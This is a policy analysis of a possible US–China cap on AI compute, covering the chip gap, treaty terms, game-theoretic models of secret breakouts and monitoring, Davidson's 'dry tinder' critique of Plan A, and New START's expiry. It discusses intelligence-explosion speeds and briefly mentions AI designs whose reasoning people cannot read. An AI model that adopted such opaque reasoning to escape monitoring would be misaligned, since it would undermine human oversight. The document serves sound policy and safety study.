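China has a large advantage in electricity. Its generating capacity reached 4,160 gigawatts (GW) at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is an increase of about 410 GW. American developers plan to add a record 86 GW in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Both increases overstate how much electricity the new capacity will generate, because about three-quarters of the Chinese increase is solar and wind, which produce well below their full capacity on average, and 24 GW of the American total is batteries, according to WAM's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach record high in 2026* (2026).

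But AI chips don't yet need anything like the 410 GW that China added in the past year. A data centre in Abilene, Texas, runs about 100,000 Nvidia chips on slightly more than 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, Huawei's entire output for 2026 would need 3 GW, which China adds about every three days. So electricity will help China only when it has many more chips to plug in. Installing 50 million such chips in one year would take about 100 GW, which is more than American developers plan to add this year but only a quarter of what China added in the past year.

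The evidence on construction is thinner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to its first running chips, not counting early planning and land permits. The first phase at Abilene took 13 months. The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, covers construction times in ten countries but not China. The historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that China does not lag behind the United States in how fast it can build data centres, but he gives no figures. Global Times reports that a Chinese cluster able to support 100,000 domestic AI chips opened in July, so China can build on a large scale.

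If construction takes 24 months, an American company that waited for the cap to expire before starting would have nothing new running for two years. Both countries could avoid this delay by putting up buildings and power lines while the cap was in force, unless the agreement counted them toward the cap.

They could also store parts. Chinese firms gathered their 13 million HBM stacks in the last few months before the American controls took effect, which shows how much a buyer with some warning can put away. TSMC also made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, according to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. (A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating.)

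Equipment is harder to store, because SMIC's foreign machines need servicing by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, as Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* pointed out in 2025. But China can still buy some useful machines freely. Epoch AI found that the Dutch firm Besi, whose machines bond one chip on top of another, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei wants to stack its processors to make up for its lack of EUV machines, and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. If that works, a five-year cap signed in 2027 would expire soon after China had found a partial way around the bottleneck that takes it longest to remove. However, Nvidia expects to sell stacked chips with much finer circuits from 2028.

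### A faster builder that is years behind

Bessent's remark in November that China is probably many years behind in chips fits most of these figures. Epoch AI expects Huawei's processors to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Huawei is falling further behind. He calculates that even if it made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. He wrote in favour of keeping export controls, but his estimate for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's.

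The case for China as the faster builder rests partly on the memory maker CXMT. Its capacity was 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and should reach 350,000 to 375,000 by the end of 2026, according to a Citrini Research report described in Maruccia's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*. Citrini says CXMT can add capacity faster than memory makers elsewhere and now has plenty of money, so its main obstacle is access to equipment. Morgan Stanley thinks CXMT could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of world capacity, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

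This ninefold increase in wafer capacity over the six years since 2020 works out at about 44% a year, far below the 80% in the illustration. Memory output grew faster than that, because each wafer now holds more memory. Still, this was one of China's great successes in chipmaking, and AI processors are harder to make.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, is more hopeful. He told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones and that the only real problem is making enough of them, 聯合新聞網 reports. He expects that shortage to ease considerably in about five years. Huawei's schedule gives his view some support. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company moved up the training version of its next processor by nine months, but admitted at the same event that it cannot meet demand.

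Liang was seeking money from his audience and Bessent was defending his government's policy, but both could be right, because a country can be many years behind and still be growing faster. The size of the present gap matters most for a cap that ends in the early 2030s, and the evidence for it is good. If the cap ends in the late 2030s, growth matters most, but the forecasts reach only to 2030.

### What Americans fear

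An American opponent of a cap could argue that it would stop the United States from using its lead in AI chips just when that lead is worth the most, while China lawfully built factories and power stations with civilian uses and kept working on an EUV machine. The United States and its allies make nearly all of the world's AI chips. Anthropic says tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry, and Ferguson quotes it as calling this "a potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity to secure our lead".

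Meanwhile, American companies would lose their reason to build computing clusters. The largest will spend about $670 billion on them this year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but would hardly spend that much on chips they could not add to their stock. Beijing, by contrast, helped pay for CXMT's factories through years of losses and could do so again. When the cap expired, China would have factories, electricity and construction crews ready, while the American chip industry would have gone years without its best customers. The United States would have given up its current lead and would probably lose the race that followed.

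The part about investment is the most persuasive because it explains how a cap could itself change the growth rates. If a stock limit held back Nvidia's output while the Chinese government kept paying for new factories, the crossing could come earlier than any forecast based on today's market predicts. A run limit would do much less damage, since companies could still buy chips to serve their users.

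The fear is weaker for factories with civilian uses, because America's allies have more of them than China does. The Korea Times reports that CXMT earned 9% of the world's revenue from ordinary memory in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate the rest, and they could also make phone memory during a cap and switch some production to HBM afterwards. TSMC could similarly fill its most advanced lines with phone processors. China would need both a long cap and discouraged American investors to surge past all of them.

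A longer term would also leave more years in which Beijing could gain control of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Ferguson describes how this might happen without an invasion, for example if Beijing asserted a right to collect customs duties on the island's trade. The American side could then lose much of its capacity before the cap expired. However, Beijing might be less tempted to try if the cap had made the chip race less urgent.

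### What China fears

A Chinese official could reply that a cap signed now would freeze China in a very weak position. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, according to 聯合新聞網. If each country kept the chips it had, Beijing would be accepting a seven-to-one American advantage by treaty. It would also give up its freedom to build more without the United States lifting any of its export controls. Washington tightened those controls in November 2026 and could do so again during the cap.

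Five years later, the official would continue, SMIC would still have no EUV machines. Nvidia, TSMC and the Korean memory makers would go back to producing tens of millions of H100-equivalents a year, and China would be about as far behind as when it signed. It would have obeyed a limit for five years that protected America's lead, and the Americans openly want a lead. The Trump administration's stated strategy is to achieve "global AI dominance", and Anthropic wants policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

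Ferguson, who supports an arms control agreement on AI, calls Beijing's fear rational. Chinese leaders also distrust how Washington talks about the chip trade. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, senior Chinese officials took this as an insult, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

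For a term of about five years, the Chinese fear is much better supported than the American one. China's memory shortage may ease by the early 2030s, but almost nobody expects it to have its own EUV machines by then. The American fear becomes reasonable at ten years or more, but only if Chinese growth is well above CXMT's record or American investment collapses.

### What each government would want from the term

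If both governments expected Chinese capacity to catch up in the same year, Washington would want the cap to end before then and Beijing after, so no date could satisfy both.

The two governments may expect China to catch up in different years, which could either help or prevent a deal. If Washington agrees with Bessent that China needs twelve years, and Beijing agrees with Liang that it needs about six, each would think that a nine-year cap favoured its own side. They could then sign it, although one of them would turn out to be wrong. But if Washington fears that China will catch up in six years, and Beijing fears that it will take twelve, Washington will want a term shorter than six years and Beijing one longer than twelve, so no term satisfies both. Fixed terms are therefore easiest to agree when both governments are confident about their own industries.

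Washington might also prefer no end date to a ten-year term. If the cap never ended, China would never get to use its spare factories, and the frozen stocks would matter after all. An American negotiator could reasonably prefer either five years or no expiry to anything in between. Beijing could accept a permanent cap only if it set the same ceiling for both countries. American companies would then have to switch off most of their chips, or China would have to be allowed to build up to the American level.

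All of this assumes the governments care mainly about who is ahead. A government more afraid of losing control of AI than of falling behind might accept an unfavourable date to get a longer pause.

### If export controls stay, loosen or lapse

Export controls could matter more than making the term several years longer or shorter. Suppose, as an illustration, that Chinese capacity grows by 60% a year with the controls and by 80% without them. When a ten-year cap expires, the American side leads 145 to 110 with the controls and trails 145 to 357 without them. Nobody knows the size of the real effect. Epoch AI says only that the controls have made progress much harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei.

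If US export controls stay as they are, Washington can accept a longer cap, and Beijing has little reason to sign a short one. The controls may also become less effective over time. Rhodium Group argues that the October 2022 restrictions greatly strengthened China's drive to make its own chips. Controls that hold China back for the first five years could therefore leave it with a more independent chip industry after fifteen years.

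Loosening export controls could mean selling China more chips or selling it the machines to make them. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to relax the controls on chips and keep those on the machines. Without a cap, selling chips helps China quickly. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. Despite the shortage of H200 orders that Bessent described, Nvidia still shipped 678,000 AI chips of all kinds to China in the first half of 2026, more than Huawei did, according to IDC figures cited by Global Times.

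Under a stock limit, selling chips to China might slow the growth of its latent capacity, because the imports would use up its allowance and could take customers away from Huawei. That benefit would probably be small, because Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep supporting its own chipmakers in case Washington changes its policy again. Under a run limit, the imports would add to the chips China could use when the cap expired. Selling chipmaking machines would be more dangerous for the United States under either kind of cap, since they would keep adding to Chinese output for years after it ended.

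If the controls lapsed with the cap, China could order foreign chips and machines the day it regained the right to use them. The chips would arrive slowly at first, because American companies would be trying to buy them too. The machines would take longer, but perhaps only by about a year if the factories were ready, and China could put up the empty buildings while the cap was still in force. CXMT began installing equipment at its new Shanghai plant in the second half of 2026 and expects to produce in volume in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

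Beijing would want the agreement to guarantee that the controls lapse with the cap, because otherwise Washington could let the cap expire and keep the controls. Washington would want the controls to continue for some years after expiry, so that China could not use imported machines for a rapid buildup. If the agreement left out the controls, Washington could change them whenever it liked, and Beijing would have to choose a term without knowing how fast its own factories could grow.

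## Does a cap get harder to keep as it ages or nears its end date?

After the two governments agree on a term, each must still decide every year whether to keep to the cap. Keeping to it could get harder for two reasons. As the end date approaches, a government has fewer years of cooperation to lose by cheating. As the cap gets older, a country that secretly breaks it may need less time to pull ahead, because its stock of chips has grown. A cap with no end date would avoid the first problem but could still have the second.

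### The last year of a fixed term

Game theorists study the end-date problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better in any one round by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and a year of racing is worth 1. A country that cheats while the other keeps its word gets 5 that year, and the other gets nothing. The victim finds out by the end of the year, and the two countries race from then on.

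If both governments know that the cap will end for good after year five, neither has a reason to hold back in year five. Cheating yields 2 more than restraint, and the race will start the next year anyway. Restraint in year four therefore cannot protect cooperation in year five, because there won't be any, so both sides cheat in year four too. The same reasoning applies to years three, two and one. This argument, called backward induction, implies that a cap with a final end date would fail as soon as it started.

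That conclusion is too strong for real governments, because it requires each of them to be certain that the cap will end on the stated date and that the other side is certain of this too. If the parties might renew, a government that cheats in the last year risks losing another term of restraint.

How likely must renewal be? Let *p* be the chance that the parties renew for another *n* years, and let *d* be the weight a government gives to next year's gains compared with this year's, here 0.95. A year of restraint is worth 2 more than a year of racing. The extra value of a renewed term, including the chance of further renewals, is therefore

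W = 2(1 + d + … + dⁿ⁻¹) + dⁿ·p·W,

which gives

W = 2(1 − dⁿ) / ((1 − d)(1 − p·dⁿ)).

Cheating in the last year brings an extra 2 immediately but gives up the chance of W, which would start a year later. A government therefore does at least as well by holding back if

d·p·W ≥ 2.

With a five-year term and a 20% chance of renewal, W is about 10.7 and 0.95 × 0.20 × 10.7 is just over 2, so a 20% chance is barely enough.

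| Length of each term | Chance of renewal needed for restraint in the last year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 53% |
| 5 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 12% |
| 20 years | 8% |

Annual renewal works worst because each renewal guarantees only one more year, and because every year is the last of its term. A five-year term requires much less optimism about renewal. Extending the term from five years to twenty helps only a little more.

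The figures depend heavily on how much a leader values future gains. A president who expects to leave office soon might value next year's gains at only 0.7 times this year's. The five-year term would then need a 47% chance of renewal, and the annual term would need 71%.

The chance of renewal can also change during the term. If a leading presidential candidate promised in year four to let the cap lapse, a government that had been counting on renewal might suddenly stop expecting it. An early decision date has a similar drawback, because a decision two years ahead not to renew leaves two years in which nobody expects cooperation to continue. Automatic renewal would make such a period less likely.

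All of this assumes that a cheater gains for one year and then faces an ordinary race. If it instead won a permanent lead worth 5 a year, its gains would total 100 at this discount rate, compared with 60 from permanent mutual restraint, so even certain renewal would not deter it from cheating.

Even a small chance of a permanent win can make cheating worthwhile as a cap nears its end date. When a five-year cap has an even chance of renewal, a government in the final year would do better by cheating if it saw more than about a 7% chance of a permanent win. If renewal were certain, that threshold would rise to 47%. A government that saw better odds than that would be tempted to cheat in the first year as well as the last, so the end date would hardly matter. The cap would then depend on whether the other side could discover the cheating and respond before it succeeded.

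### Why a secret advance gets faster

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how the time to respond changes during a pause. The model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI systems more capable but continue safety research, and their stocks of computing power keep growing. In this report's terms, this is a strict run limit with no limit on chips.

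The follower can advance through its own research or through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader's work. At the start, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less to learn from the leader as it catches up, and must rely mostly on its own research to finish. It therefore takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

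In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Neither country's best system has changed by then, so the leader appears to be as far ahead as ever, but the follower can catch up in 8.6 months. After two years of the pause, it needs only 5.7 months.

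An inspection system that was good enough at the start can therefore become useless even if it works as well as it did then. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret programme, they would find one that began on the first day two months before the follower could overtake the leader, but they would find one that began in month 12 only after the follower had done so.

### What the governments would pay to prevent it

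Gan then asks whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter a secret advance. In the model, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0.

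Let *m* be the average number of discoveries per month that inspectors would make while a secret programme was running, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e⁻ᵐʷ. A country does at least as well by complying if

2.5 ≥ 3.2·e⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0·(1 − e⁻ᵐʷ),

which means that *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. When the window halves, the inspectors have to work twice as fast.

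The other constraint is the cost of monitoring, which is 27*m* for each country. Restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two constraints meet when the window is 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, a government would rather race than pay for the inspections.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost to each country (limit 1.5) |
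|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes the limit at month 18.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, the governments would never start the pause. If it cost half as much, they could sustain the pause until at least month 31.8 of a planned 36. If the leader needed two months to restart its own programme after a discovery, the cost would pass the limit at month 10.9. The same would happen if compute doubled every three months.

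These dates depend on assumed inputs, so none of them is a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost himself. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. One result ranges from "never" to "almost the whole pause" when a single unmeasured cost is halved or doubled, so negotiators cannot use it to decide how many months to write into a treaty. The direction of the effect is much better supported. As long as compute grows and the leader stands still, a later secret advance will be faster.

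Being overtaken may not be a disaster. In Gan's own simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower can no longer learn from the leader once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. The shrinking window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack its rival's data centres.

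Gan's standard for a successful cap is too easy in another respect. Inspectors only have to make cheating a bad bet, and at the start of the pause a 32% chance of catching the cheater in time is enough, so 68% of breakouts would succeed. Even if both governments paid the most they would accept, a breakout on the first day would still have about a 51% chance of success, which few defence ministries would tolerate.

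### Does more fear of AI help?

The threat to restart deters a breakout only if the government that discovers one is willing to carry it out. In Gan's main example, a race is bad but better than waiting. He also tries much higher risks, under which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

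In the model, safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart the race becomes believable. Governments could then sustain the cap until month 10.4. For the first six months, nothing in the model sustains the cap, so the parties would have to rely on trust or some other punishment.

Lower risks cause the opposite problem. If a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to resume it if the other side cheats is believable from the first day, but the governments gain so little from restraint that they become unwilling to pay for monitoring almost immediately. A cap seems to need governments that are frightened enough to pay for monitoring but still willing to race if the other side cheats.

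Safety research can also make restraint safer, and therefore more valuable, if both countries commit to the same amount and inspectors check that they do it. The follower could still catch up just as quickly, but it would have more to lose by trying. Gan calculates that this inspected commitment would extend the cap in his main example from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### When a scheduled restart protects the leader

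An end date limits how long the leader is exposed to a secret advance by the follower, an advantage that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. If the leader is going to restart soon anyway, it is exposed only until then. Under Gan's condition, the leader keeps its lead if either its response time or the time left in the pause is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up.

At month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, the remaining time drops below the catch-up time. A follower that starts cheating after that cannot overtake the leader before the restart, even if inspectors find nothing. This is also why the version with cheaper monitoring appears to stop at month 31.8, although the governments are still willing to pay.

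Between months 18.9 and 31.8, though, monitoring in the main example costs too much and the restart is too far away to help. A shorter pause would avoid this gap. At month 18.9 the catch-up time is 6.9 months, so the restart is already close enough if the whole pause lasts less than about 26 months. By these figures, a two-year pause could hold throughout, while a three-year pause would be at risk for about 13 months. The 26-month limit is as uncertain as the inputs behind it, and Gan's game does not put a value on what a follower might gain by narrowing the gap just before the restart. But the example shows how a short fixed term can make a cap safer even though it brings the last year closer.

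Renewal removes this protection. If the governments extended the 36-month pause for another three years just before it ended, the restart would again be far away, but the follower could now catch up in less than 4.2 months. In Gan's example, the renewed pause would therefore need monitoring about three times as fast as the first pause needed at its start. The hope of renewal discourages cheating in the last year, but renewal itself starts a new term with much less time to respond. Gan suggests that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, but he does not model it.

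### Rivals with similar amounts of compute

The follower in Gan's main example is very weak. Its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which is what it could achieve with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and it relies on the leader for nearly everything else. A stronger follower relies less on the leader, so it slows down less as it gets close to the leader.

| Follower, six months behind | Catch-up time at the start | Cap holds until |
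|---|---|---|
| Own research at 13% of leader's speed | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| Own research at 27% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| Own research at 42% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Equal compute, nothing learned from the leader | 4.4 months | Never |

China is probably closer to the middle rows than to the first. Bernstein estimates that it had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, which would imply a research speed of about 37% of America's if Chinese labs used their chips equally well and for the same purposes. At that speed, cooperation would end somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. If monitoring cost half as much, there would be enough time for an agreement to start even if the follower had equal compute.

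If the two countries are also equally capable, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day, and how long the cap can hold depends mainly on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan finds that the cap can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead equals 12 months of full-speed progress, but cannot hold at all if six months is enough.

The choice of term is harder because a long cap that let China catch up in chips would become more dangerous for both countries, apart from the question of who would be ahead when it ended. The United States would have less time to respond to a Chinese breakout, and in a close contest it could quickly gain a decisive lead over China by cheating.

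### Plan A and "dry tinder"

Gan is concerned with cheating while a cap is in force. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worries about what happens to the accumulated compute if the cap collapses. He criticises Plan A, which mainly restricts software progress and lets the countries keep building data centres. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with flammable wood.

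In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040 than it would have been before this growth.

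Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, acknowledged the problem on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 but guessed that ten times the compute would bring only a threefold speed-up. The difference is large by 2040. The table shows how long an explosion would take with the extra compute if it would take a year without it.

| If the deal collapses in | Five times faster per tenfold compute | Three times faster |
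|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest of these times are hard to believe. A LessWrong commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps in research take time regardless of how many chips are available. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result, for example, would by itself take longer than 14 hours. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on the 14-hour estimate, because even 41 days would leave two governments very little time to notice the collapse, agree on what was happening and negotiate a new deal.

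Software adds to the danger. Under Plan A, companies must publish their new algorithms, and regulators decide which ones are too dangerous to use. By the mid-2030s, many banned techniques could be public, and a country that broke the deal could start using all of them immediately. More countries and companies would also have enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion on their own.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson says that if an uncontrolled explosion in 2030 would almost certainly kill everyone, making a later one faster adds little to the risk. But if compute shortages would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

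### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

The AI Futures Project's main answer is to make the build-up reversible. Each country would put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival. If the deal broke down, each country would lose its new data centres and be left with what it had at the start. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and thinks Plan A could work without it, but at greater risk.

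Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation within days, or that a rival could destroy the machines before the cheater copied its best models elsewhere. His greatest worry, and his strongest objection, is that the victim would decide not to act. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also keep their older chips in storage, and the United States has 80% of those and China 8%. If the United States cheated and China carried out the threat to destroy the machines, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. China would also destroy a large part of the world economy, because it would have to destroy the new chip factories and robots too to stop the United States from quickly rebuilding.

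A Chinese government would do this only if it feared an intelligence explosion more than American dominance. It might hold that view when it signed the deal in 2029 but abandon it by 2038. Davidson suggests that AI systems could destroy the data centres automatically, without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then set off an attack on another country's economy, and neither government seems likely to agree to that.

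Davidson would rather limit hardware first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. He admits this has a serious drawback, because developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, while those with less may turn to more efficient designs whose reasoning people cannot read. But governments can relax a hardware limit later, whereas if they started by building data centres, they would have to destroy them to change course.

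The AI Futures Project has partly conceded the point. *Additional research for Plan A* says that a version of the plan that mainly limits compute would be one way to address Davidson's criticism and would be easier to enforce. A commenter there who writes as one of the plan's authors objects that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects, so it is safer to let compute grow than to let software improve. That is a good argument against a hardware limit that leaves software research open. But Plan A also publishes its algorithms, so it depends on regulators slowing the research itself.

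### Which caps stop the clock?

In Gan's main example, compute grows about ninefold in the 18.9 months before cooperation fails. Other caps would take longer to allow that much growth, or would never allow it. This is only a rough comparison, because slower growth would also slow the secret programme.

| Type of cap | Growth in compute | Time to grow ninefold |
|---|---|---|
| Run limit, at Gan's growth rate | Doubles every six months | 19 months |
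| Plan A, at its 2034–2040 growth rates | 26% to 100% a year | 3 to 9.5 years |
| Output limit, with one million chips at the start and one million more each year | Sixfold in five years | 8 years |
| Stock limit | None | Never |

A limit on training runs does not slow the growth in compute that makes a cap harder to keep, but a limit on chip output slows it more each year. The same number of new chips adds a smaller percentage to a larger stock. Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040 might or might not last long enough, depending on how quickly its data centres grew. The rivals in Plan A would also be much closer in compute than those in Gan's main example, so the pause would need cheaper or faster monitoring to hold.

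Only the stock limit stops the number of legal chips from growing, which prevents the effect Gan describes. Better software could still shorten the response window. At Scher and colleagues' figure, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of three each year, or nine in two years, almost as fast as Gan's growth in chips. Research would probably slow under a stock limit, since developers test new ideas on large numbers of chips, but nobody knows by how much.

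A limit on chip stocks also shifts growth into the capacity to make chips. In the earlier example, the country's factories triple their capacity during a five-year cap. If the country openly broke the cap at the start, it would need twelve months to double its stock, but by year five it would need only four. Secret production would also become easier, because diverting 1% of the factories' output would yield 30,000 chips a year instead of 10,000. To prevent this, the cap would also have to limit chipmaking capacity, and the governments would have to accept restrictions on factories that also make chips for phones.

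## What does the expiry of New START show about renewal?

Two rivals are more likely to comply with a fixed-term agreement in its last years if they expect to renew it. New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty, is the best recent example of how that expectation can fail. The treaty had a fixed term, an extension clause and inspections. The two countries extended it two days before it was first due to expire, but inspections and data exchanges later stopped. It expired on 5 February 2026, when the United States had still not answered a Russian offer to keep to its limits.

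### One extension and no more

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years. The two governments could extend it once, by up to five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 launchers (missiles and bombers) and own up to 800 launchers in total, including idle ones. The negotiators counted idle launchers so that neither country could keep a large reserve and suddenly put it into service.

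New START nearly expired at its first deadline. Donald Trump's first administration held few constructive arms control talks with Russia until late 2020, when it offered a short extension if Moscow accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, which Moscow refused. Joe Biden took office sixteen days before the deadline, and he and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend the treaty for the full five years. Their governments completed the exchange of diplomatic notes on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire. Biden did not need a new Senate vote because the Senate had already approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty.

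This renewal was legally easy, but politically it depended on lucky timing. If the treaty had taken effect a month earlier, it would have expired while Trump was still president and Russia was still refusing his terms. A five-year compute cap signed in early 2027 would expire in early 2032, at the start of an American presidential election year. Negotiators could avoid that by choosing a different term.

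The 2021 extension was also the only one the treaty allowed. After that, the two countries could formally keep the limits only through a new agreement, and a new treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate.

### The inspections stopped first

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The treaty ran without inspections for almost six of its fifteen years.

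In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia to lose in Ukraine. New START has no suspension clause, and the State Department called the move legally invalid, but inspections did not resume. Russia also stopped sharing data on its forces, notifications about them and telemetry, the signals that a missile transmits during a test flight. The United States then withheld the same kinds of information from Russia.

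Moscow promised to respect the numerical limits anyway, and seems mostly to have done so. State Department reports found no large-scale Russian activity above them, though the 2024 report said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have slightly exceeded it. American analysts based that judgement on satellites and other intelligence.

This is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants a cap to survive a period of bad relations between the two governments. But losing inspectors would probably weaken a compute cap more than a treaty like New START. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but two data centres that look the same from above may hold very different numbers of chips. Analysts could use power consumption to help estimate how many chips are running, but not how many are in storage.

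The lack of inspections also made renewal harder to defend. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension naive and argued that an agreement nobody can enforce does nothing for American security. Any president who wanted to keep the limits in 2026 would have had to answer this criticism without recent inspection reports.

### An offer without an answer

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for one year after expiry if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. In January a White House official said that the president would clarify his plans for arms control "on his own timeline" (CBS News, *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*, 2026), but the treaty expired before he had done so. On 4 February the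 Russian foreign ministry confirmed that Washington had never formally replied to Putin's offer (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026).

American and Russian officials made a last attempt to preserve New START's limits while meeting in Abu Dhabi about Ukraine. Axios reported that they discussed observing the limits informally for six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the arms control talks but said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. On the day of expiry, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead.

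Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. He said Moscow would base its conduct on a daily analysis of American military policy, according to TASS's *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies*. This moratorium has no end date or notice period, so either country can leave it on any day, and without data exchanges the other might not find out for some time.

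### What each side could load, and what it has done

New START limited each country's deployed warheads but not those in storage. The United States has about 1,930 in storage, according to topwar.ru's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian summary of a survey by Hans Kristensen and colleagues. Both countries also have missiles that can hold more warheads than they now carry, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates how many each country could add.

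| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time the United States would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Several years to refill 50 empty silos |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500, or 800–900 in theory | 200–300 | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases |

If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. The federation thinks this very unlikely. A submarine whose missiles all carry the maximum load gives commanders fewer options, and the American nuclear programme is already short of the money and staff the work needs. Some land-based missiles would also need new parts to hold several warheads, according to The War Zone's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean*.

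Bombers are the quickest way to deploy more warheads, and they were also the largest gap in New START's counting rules. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. A compute cap could have a similar gap if it counted processors but ignored how much memory each one had.

Since New START expired, the US Air Force has said it is ready to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and return all its B-52 bombers to nuclear duty if the president orders it, according to il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. Thirty of the 76 B-52s now carry only conventional weapons. The Navy could also reopen the four missile tubes it closed on each of its Ohio-class submarines to comply with the treaty.

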